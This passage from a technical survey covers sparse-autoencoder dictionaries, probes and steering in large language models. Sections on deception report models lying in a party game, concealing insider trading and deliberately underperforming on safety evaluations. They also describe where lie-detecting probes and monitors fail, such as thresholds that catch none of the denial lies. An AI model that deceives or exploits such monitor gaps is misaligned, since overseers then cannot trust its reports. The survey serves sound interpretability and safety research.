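Goodfire found that some features in Llama 3 8B steer the model reliably, while others that look very similar do almost nothing. The company suspects that the model builds some concepts over several layers. Suppose the layers up to the dictionary's position contribute 4 units along a concept's direction and later layers contribute another 6. Setting the feature to zero removes only the first 4, unless the later layers respond to the change. The concept then seems to have little influence, although the experiment removed less than half of its contribution.

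A dictionary at layer 50 also can't show where a concept first appeared, because the residual stream there combines the outputs of all earlier layers. It can't describe anything the model computes only in the last 29 layers, and it can't distinguish a concept the model has stopped representing by layer 50 from one it never represented.

Researchers can use probes to choose the layer with little compute. A probe for the 70B model has only 8,193 parameters, so a researcher can train one at each of the 80 layers and then train a dictionary at the layer where the property is easiest to detect. That layer may not be the best one for steering, which the researcher has to test separately.

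Covering more layers would not capture all of the model's computation. Goodfire says its dictionaries capture only a fraction of it, partly because the training text was limited and partly because no SAE yet reconstructs activations completely. It cites early evidence from Engels and colleagues that larger dictionaries alone won't make the reconstruction complete.

### Two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

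In April 2025, Goodfire released two dictionaries for layer 37 of R1. It trained one on a general collection of reasoning problems, which it also published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset for mathematical reasoning. According to Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics dictionary has four features for each of the layer's 7,168 dimensions, or 28,672 in total, and keeps the 128 strongest for each token. The general dictionary may have the same width, since the five features Goodfire shows from it all have numbers below 25,000.

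The mathematics dictionary takes up about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per weight, while R1 takes up 671 GB. Goodfire therefore also published databases of the passages that most strongly activate each feature. Someone with a laptop can use these to search for features related to, for example, checking an answer, and judge whether each feature's passages have anything in common. Without running R1, they can't see how a feature responds to new text, steer with it or measure how well the dictionary reconstructs R1's activations.

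The R1 databases contain only the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and such passages can also make a feature look clearer than it is. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reduces this problem by giving its labelling model five of a feature's strongest passages and five chosen at random from all those on which the feature is active.

The first general dictionary that Goodfire uploaded was the wrong one, and the company replaced it on April 17, 2025. Anyone who downloaded it earlier may still have the wrong file. The most direct way to test a dictionary is to reconstruct some of R1's activations with it, which requires running the model as far as layer 37. Those layers take up roughly 400 GB, so six 80 GB GPUs could hold them, but steering requires the whole model.

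### What expert routing adds

R1 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models. In most of R1's layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, but a residual-stream dictionary does not record which ones. If different experts produce nearly the same vector for two tokens, the dictionary assigns both tokens the same features.

Researchers can also record which experts process each token. Listing the experts that R1 chose up to layer 37 takes about 280 bytes per token, compared with 14,336 bytes for one activation. Researchers could then check whether a feature tends to appear when particular experts are active, and switch those experts off to see whether it disappears.

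*SAE Interprets MoE* used dictionaries to study the experts in mixture-of-experts models and concluded that they specialize in narrow ways that people can understand. Researchers have not agreed on the best unit of analysis for these models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) interprets them at the level of experts, while *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks beyond that level.

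Routing also complicates steering. Adding a direction at layer 37 changes the input to every later router, and some of them may then route to different experts. When that happens, the change in the answer reflects both the feature and the switch in experts. Comparing the experts used with and without steering would show how often they change.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire has not released its dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking. In September 2026, its Hugging Face page listed six models, including the Llama and R1 dictionaries but nothing for Kimi.

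The company used the dictionary to change the model's chain of thought while the model was writing it. In February 2026, the company showed examples of features and steered answers, but it did not publish the dictionary's layer, width, L0 or reconstruction scores. The demonstration is good evidence that steering with dictionary features can work in a trillion-parameter model, but outsiders cannot check how many of the features are meaningful or how often steering fails.

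Another group could train its own dictionary, because Moonshot has released the weights and Goodfire has described how it recorded the activations. The new dictionary's features would probably differ from Goodfire's, so the group could test the general method but not the particular features in the demonstration.

### Later dictionaries

Most later releases are for smaller models. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* offers dictionaries by Andy Arditi for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's June 2026 list of releases includes new dictionaries for Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. No public dictionaries appear to exist for gpt-oss-120b, the large GLM models or the largest Qwen models.

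*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, with four features per dimension and 64 active at a time. It used five million tokens of Wikipedia text, repeated about 16 times. Goodfire recommends far more text for large models, but the paper aimed to study how a few enormous activations affect dictionaries in ten models, not to supply a general-purpose dictionary.

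The paper measures the share of variance that a dictionary fails to explain, first in the usual way and then without the single direction along which activations vary most. If that direction accounts for 90% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but misses half of the remaining variance scores 5% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

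## Testing whether a dictionary describes the model

A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately from a few active features but still divide them into units that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has one direction for French text and another, at right angles to it, for recipes, and adds both when it reads a French recipe. A dictionary with those two features rebuilds every activation exactly. But if French recipes are common, a third feature that combines the two directions can rebuild them just as exactly with one active feature instead of two. This lowers L0, so training favours the third feature, although the model has no separate unit for French recipes.

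Researchers can directly measure whether a dictionary recovers the right features only if they built the data from known features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes one such experiment with 128 features. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50, although a larger K normally improves reconstruction. Nobody has a list of the true features of Llama 3.1 8B, and one may not exist, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

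### Training again with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

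This test produced the 30% overlap between the 131K-feature dictionaries trained on one of Llama 3 8B's MLPs. The overlap was 42% for 32K-feature dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features have clear meanings, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated.

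A feature that disappears with a new seed isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

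Removing unstable features from the reconstruction did little damage, even though four times as many of them were removed as stable features. The unstable features activate less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), but the larger number removed more than offsets this.

The unstable features still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. If a model represents something in a plane, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, a dictionary can cover that plane with many different sets of directions, and the random seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane but not its individual features. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

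More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The older ReLU design had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance at a similar L0 (83% compared with 89%).

These results may be too optimistic for Llama. The GPT-2 dictionaries had an eighth as many features as the Llama ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features across training runs. If 70% of the features have no match in a second run, the unmatched ones may matter more than they did in GPT-2.

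### Comparing with an untrained model

SAEs can find plausible features even in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares these features with those found in trained models, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained dictionaries on the normal models and on three kinds of random ones. The first was the model before its first training step. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so features had nothing consistent to respond to.

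Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then described 100 features from each dictionary and used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In many settings, including the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. Only the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest model, so the problem may be worse at the scale of Llama and Qwen, which the study did not test. Trained and random models often had similar reconstruction scores too.

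Layers with random weights still give different outputs for different words, so a dictionary can find a feature for a single word. A language model can easily describe such a feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

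The seed test also distinguishes the two cases. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply on a randomly initialized GPT-2, while the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### Comparing with plain probes

If features correspond to the model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them might need less data than an ordinary probe and be less easily misled by accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B with a 128K dictionary from Llama Scope.

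The classifier for each task was a logistic regression trained on the dictionary features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

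The comparison tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had the baselines. For each task, the procedure selected the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data on Gemma, it selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also had no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or training labels were wrong. The results on Llama were the same in all four conditions, except that SAE probes did better on a few tasks.

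An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. SAE probes then won 19.6% of the time against plain probes that used only the last token. When the plain probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a more safety-relevant task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A plain probe was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

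The team also trained a plain probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of on the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, so the dictionary had probably discarded information about harmful intent.

### How automatic labels go wrong

Researchers usually have a language model label each feature after showing it the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the activating tokens marked. To score the label, they give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask which passages activate the feature or which have the right tokens marked.

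A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature is a good classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma dictionary that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The passages used for labelling presumably contained many Italian scientists.

Labels based on a feature's strongest activations may also fail to describe its weaker ones. A feature that is active on 0.4% of tokens activates 40,000 times in ten million tokens, so a label based on one activation in each of 20 passages covers only one in 2,000. Smith and colleagues list weak activations that don't seem interpretable among the faults of current SAEs. They also warn that the usual average score for a dictionary counts every feature equally. A few features with no clear meaning barely lower that average even if they are active very often,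 so the team explored weighting features by how often they activate.

Some labels are accurate only for certain kinds of text. One Gemma feature, labelled as responding to living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so a more accurate label would have mentioned English.

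In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labels for a harder concept, lying. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Lying is the easiest way to win, and all 38 models they tried lied at least once.

Researchers used Goodfire's dashboard to find features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels related to deception, then changed their strengths. None of these changes stopped the model from lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so steering could work in principle. In a separate test with a Gemma dictionary, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the lies, while one for secrecy was reliably active.

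The labels may be inaccurate, but the steering result alone can't establish that, because similar features or later layers may have kept the behaviour going after each edit. DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran as few as two games with some models and call their results preliminary. Their subtitle, which describes current safety tools as "blind", goes well beyond this evidence.

Ignoring the labels worked better. On 149 prompts about insider trading, a Llama 70B model's average feature activations differed between cases where it made the illegal trade and cases where it refused. In the 8B dictionary, however, the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", so the difference may reflect the vocabulary of trading rather than dishonesty.

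### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature with an accurate label may miss some cases of the concept. One reason is that features split into narrower ones in wider dictionaries. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, neither of which activates on every use of the word.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of a direction s, for words that start with S, and a direction t, for the word itself. A dictionary could have one feature for each direction, and both would be active on "short". But if the second feature's direction is s + t, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation just as accurately, with one fewer active feature. The "starts with S" feature then responds to "sun" and "seven" but not to "short". The passages that activate it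 most strongly all fit its label, so someone who reads only those won't notice that it misses "short".

A plain probe for the same concept can reveal absorption. If the probe responds strongly to a word but the feature doesn't, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction, that other feature has probably absorbed the concept. This could also happen with safety-related concepts. For example, a general deception feature might stay inactive during a bluff in a game because a more specific bluffing feature has absorbed the concept. This is one possible explanation for the inactive features in the Gemma test, but DeLeeuw and colleagues did not check it.

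### The dispute over the value of SAEs

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would put less effort into basic research on SAEs. They had hoped that capturing a model's concepts in a dictionary would make some practical task easier, but their results on harmful requests were evidence against this. They would not have changed direction because of those results alone, but other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression. The team also doubted that anyone could fix all the known faults of SAEs, including absorption, and was unsure whether models have a single true set of concepts.

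A dictionary had helped the team notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a classifier could have exploited, and they expected SAEs to remain useful for this kind of debugging. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the team's broader move towards methods that researchers can test on tasks connected to specific safety goals.

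Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAEs to edit classifiers, replied that the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that relies on a few understandable concepts doesn't necessarily generalize better than one that uses everything. This seems right for the probes that used only a few features, but it doesn't explain why a plain probe did worse on the dictionary's reconstruction, since that probe could use any number of features.

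Marks sees more value in cases where researchers know about an unwanted concept but lack the data to isolate it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed its gender features without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

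Other researchers have changed the design of SAEs to correct particular faults. Matryoshka dictionaries, whose first features must reconstruct the activations without the later ones, reduce absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first features and "short" is not, the "starts with S" feature has to be active on "short" too. Smith and colleagues call the improvement substantial. To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several training runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Repeating the training is practical for GPT-2 but much less so for a 70B model.

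*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) changes how a dictionary chooses its active features. In many designs, a feature can rank highly because its encoder weights are large, even if its direction matches the activation poorly. The new method applies a learned transformation to the activations, then uses one direction of length 1 per feature, both to detect the feature and to rebuild the activation. With a limited number of features, it beat standard SAEs and the original activations on SAEBench, a set of tests for dictionaries, but its gains were marginal on the probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The paper's claim that newer SAEs have addressed the earlier objections is therefore too strong, particularly since the experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

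The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers work up to October 2026, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and baselines. In one comparison, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards a chosen language. A direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers. The survey recommends a plain probe or direction when researchers already know which concept they want. SAEs are more attractive when researchers don't know what to look for, or want to use one set of features for many questions. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, because most of the negative results concern concepts researchers had chosen in advance.

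### Checking a claim that "feature N means X"

1. **Turn the label into a prediction.** Write down which texts should activate the feature and which similar ones should not. For living rooms, the list could include other languages, paraphrases and descriptions of kitchens.

2. **Test it on new text.** Sample the feature's strong, medium and weak activations and count how many fit X. Separately, collect passages that contain X and count how many activate the feature.

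3. **Train a plain probe for X at the same layer.** Where the probe responds and the feature doesn't, look for another feature that has absorbed or split off part of the concept.

4. **Retrain the dictionary with another seed.** Look for a feature whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. Use at least as much text as in the first run.

5. **Train a dictionary on a randomized copy of the model.** Keep the scale of the weights the same. If this dictionary has an equally good feature for X, the original feature is not evidence that the model learned X.

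6. **Change the feature while the model runs**, if the claim is that the model uses X. Leave the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild as it was, and compare the effect with equally large changes in other directions. Check whether other behaviours change too.

If most activations in step 2 don't fit X, the researcher should reject the claim. If they fit but the feature misses many cases of X, the researcher should narrow the claim, for example to "living rooms, in English". A feature that fails step 4 or 5 may still be a useful detector, but the researcher shouldn't present it as one of the model's own units. Passing step 6 shows that the edit affects behaviour, but not that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before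 the edit.

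## Detecting and changing behaviour with features, probes and steering

Researchers use directions from dictionaries, probes and simple averages to detect a behaviour while a model runs, or to make the behaviour more or less likely.

### How researchers build a detector

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) studies deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its work on deception illustrates the usual steps for probing and steering.

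1. Collect contrasting examples. They took 306 true statements and gave the model each one twice as its own answer, once under a system prompt for an honest assistant and once under a prompt for a deceptive one. They cut the last five words, so the answer could still end truthfully or falsely.
2. Choose which tokens to read. They read only the answer, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which a probe could simply recognize.
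3. Find a direction d, either by logistic regression or by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The score of a new text is the average of d · h over the chosen tokens. With a dictionary, researchers pick the features whose activity differs most between the two groups.
4. Set a threshold. A common choice is the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed.
5. Test on different material. They used scenarios that give the model a reason to lie, which look nothing like the training statements.

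Attention carries information from the system prompt into the answer, so the probe may detect the instruction to deceive rather than an intention to deceive. The last step is the main protection against this. The choice of examples also helps. In 29% of the negative examples for sycophancy, the model agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had learned only to recognize agreement would misclassify them.

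A threshold that allows 1% false positives still produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If a monitor checks a million answers a day and 100 of them are lies, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches half the lies, only about one in 200 flagged answers is a lie.

### How researchers steer a model

1. Find a direction d, as for a detector.
2. Scale it. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that adding it once moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it.
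3. Replace h with h + αd at one or more layers while the model runs.
4. Repeat this for a range of α, including negative values. They used −2 to 2.
5. At each α, measure both the intended change and any damage to the model's answers.

Unscaled values of α are hard to compare between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used an α of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Qwen3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the steered layer.

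The best direction for detecting a behaviour is often not the best for steering. For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected better, while the difference of averages steered better. One likely reason is that a classifier also learns to cancel noise. Suppose a behaviour raises the first entry of an activation by 1, while unrelated noise moves the first two entries up and down together. The difference of averages is (1, 0). Logistic regression learns something close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the noise. This direction detects the behaviour better, but adding it to an activation also lowers the second entry, which the behaviour leaves unchanged.

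The pattern reversed for sycophancy, partly because of the data, so it isn't a general rule. The best layer for steering can also be much earlier than the best layer for detection.

### What Alibaba did with Qwen-Scope

The Qwen team tried its dictionaries on a range of practical tasks. The evidence varies a great deal.

| Application | Evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a Chinese-language feature in an English answer | one example | nothing |
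| Steering a story into classical Chinese | one example | nothing |
| Removing a language's direction just before the model switches to it | switching rates in five models | an unrelated language's direction |
| Detecting toxic text | 1,000 test texts in each of 13 languages | no other classifier |
| Estimating how redundant a benchmark is | 17 benchmarks | rankings of 26 model checkpoints |
| Writing safety training data | one 8B model | the same amount of real or untargeted synthetic data |
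| Adding a feature-based loss to fine-tuning | switching rates in five models | three other training methods |
| Adding steered bad examples to reinforcement learning | three models | ordinary reinforcement learning |

#### Unwanted language mixing

In the first example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by strength, found a very active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The new answer was entirely in English. An instruction to reply only in English might have worked as well, but *Qwen-Scope* does not test this.

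In measurements across five models, the Chinese feature's value rose over the tokens before the first Chinese token. Subtracting that feature's direction at the last token before the switch made switching rarer, and subtracting more of it had a larger effect. Subtracting an unrelated language's direction made almost no difference.

To avoid intervening every time the model runs, the team built the suppression into fine-tuning. To discourage switches into Chinese, for example, it added a penalty on text in other languages:

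L = L_ordinary + λ Σ ReLU(f_s(x) − a_s)

Here f_s(x) is the value of Chinese feature s before the dictionary sets weak features to zero, and a_s is that feature's usual value in the language of the text. The penalty applies only when the feature is stronger than usual.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets, 0.81% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers contained unexpected Chinese. The feature-based loss reduced this to 0.22%, compared with 0.66% for added reinforcement learning and 0.53% for a penalty baseline. Unexpected Korean fell from 0.36% to zero. In Qwen3-8B, Chinese fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, only slightly better than the 0.70% that both alternatives achieved. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on Russian in the 8B model with the smaller dataset, although the team writes that its method consistently beats the baselines. Effects on general ability were mixed, with the 8B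 model losing two points on MMLU and gaining more than two on a coding test.

#### Toxic text in 13 languages

For toxicity, the team calculated how much more often each feature is active on toxic texts than on clean ones:

Δ_f = P(f active | toxic) − P(f active | clean)

It kept the few features with the largest difference and flagged a text as toxic if any of them was active on any token. Each language had 4,000 examples for choosing features and 1,000 for testing. In English, the rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Since half the test texts were toxic, flagging everything would score 0.67.

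Features chosen on English text worked well in Russian, French and several other European languages, less well in Chinese and Arabic, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. Choosing features with a tenth of the data preserved about 99% of the performance. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a plain probe might do as well with the same examples. The rule's clearer advantage is that a reader can trace every alarm to a particular feature and token.

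#### Overlap between benchmarks

Developers often want a smaller set of test questions that ranks models in the same order. Finding one normally requires running many models. The Qwen team instead recorded which features were active at the last token of each question. If c_n is the average share of a benchmark's features that n random questions activate, and the benchmark has N questions and F features in all, its redundancy is

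R = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

The score is high when a few questions cover most of the features and the benchmark has few features for its size. Across 17 benchmarks, its rank correlation with redundancy measured from the 26 checkpoints' scores was about 0.85.

The team also compared features between benchmarks. MATH, which contains competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K's school-level problems activate, while GSM8K activates 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That seems too confident, because feature overlap only partly predicts whether two benchmarks give models similar scores. The correlation across 28 pairs of benchmarks was 0.68, or about 0.76 after allowing for general ability.

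#### Safety data and repetition

The team looked for safety-related features that existing training data did not activate, had GPT-4 write requests to match the features' descriptions, and kept the requests that activated those features. Qwen3-8B scored 77.75% on safety after fine-tuning on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 generated ones, compared with 71.75% after fine-tuning on 8,000 real examples. The improvement came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% compared with 34.5%), as the model complied with slightly more harmful ones (24% compared with 22%).

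The team also targeted endless repetition, which is too rare for reinforcement learning to correct efficiently. They found features that grow stronger as a model repeats itself. Amplifying these features made repetition more common, and suppressing them made it less common. But the same features are active when a model properly repeats a user's question, so penalizing them in training could do harm. The team instead steered one answer in each group into repetition, which gave the training a bad example to penalize. In all three models, repetition then fell further and much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team reports no comparison with repetitive answers made more simply, for instance by copying a sentence many times, so it is unclear how much the dictionary contributed.

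### Detecting lies in Llama 3.3 70B

Researchers can do much of this without a dictionary. Bajwa and Poesio took their paired prompts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The tests included answers in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, and how well a probe does this largely determines the number of false alarms. Its advantage was smaller when separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

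Later tests on the same model show how much the error rate depends on the kind of lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by the tested models. They trained a logistic regression probe on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions, and applied it at layer 40 of 80.

The probe had an AUC of 0.971 on lies that Llama told under system prompts new to the study. On the benchmark's insider-trading set it did worse than chance, tending to score honest answers above lies. A third set contained 139 lies, nearly all of them denials of knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUC there was 0.936, but a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers caught none of the lies. That threshold was set on different text, and the lies scored below it even though they generally scored higher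 than the honest answers in their own set. When thresholds were instead set to flag 1% of each benchmark dataset's own honest answers, the probe caught an average of 32% of lies across the datasets. None of the six detectors tested this way caught half the lies on any of four models.

The choice of layer mattered too. At layer 20, the same kind of probe had an AUC of only 0.109 on the denials.

Model size also affects detection. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for deceptive arguments on Llama and Qwen models. The probes were no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% accurate above seven billion. Accuracy exceeded 90% in the reasoning versions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B and argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

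#### Are the test lies really lies?

These rates are valid only if the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. In the insider-trading scenario, for example, the prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha, so it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead its manager or writing a character who is trying to.

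Some behaviour supports the second reading. Given a prompt about a secret-service agent hiding a security breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigidly upright posture before it lied to the president. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a question about a virus and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to admit.

Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, follow-up questions rarely got it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. A probe that works on such examples could still be useful for debugging, but a good score on them is weak evidence that the probe would catch a model pursuing a hidden goal.

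#### Simpler ways to catch a lie

Researchers can also detect lies without a probe by asking the model to judge its own answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model, such as Qwen3-32B, to classify its own answer was a strong way to detect lies. In a 2026 lie-detection competition, the top entries included methods that had the suspect model judge its own transcript. On the eight datasets Al Zami and colleagues could read, their probe would have placed fifth of 30. Asking takes another run of the model, while a probe needs only one dot product per token. Probes may also catch lies that can't be detected from the text alone. On Liars' Bench, a language model reading the transcript was the strongest detector overall but couldn't identify the false denials of knowledge.

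### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions that control character traits. For each trait, they generated 200 answers by combining 20 questions that tend to bring it out with five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the mean for answers given under the suppressing prompts from the mean for those given under the encouraging prompts to get the vector. They steered models with these vectors, used them to detect shifts in character during fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent such shifts.

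*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Raising a trait damaged coherence sooner and more sharply than suppressing it did.

Standard tests missed much of this damage. For five of the six traits, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% at steering strengths where the text was incoherent. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without being able to write a sensible paragraph. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only modestly, and coherence collapsed at lower strengths. As with Goodfire's pirate feature, researchers need to read or grade the steered answers directly.

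Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream was a mistake, because it also contains information unrelated to the trait. They traced the traits to three attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama. Steering only those heads gave the best balance of trait and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. On Llama, steering the residual stream just after attention did better at raising the three harmful traits.

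### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where a model's usual character lies among all those it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and consultant, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. They used a language model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

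The main dimension along which these vectors differed was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers, consultants and the model's default character were near the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, when asked to be an economist, the steered Qwen wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time.

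A model's position on the axis also shifts during a conversation. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away in therapy-like chats and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Position correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn, partly because the character the model plays also matters. Demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

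To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when a model moves too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

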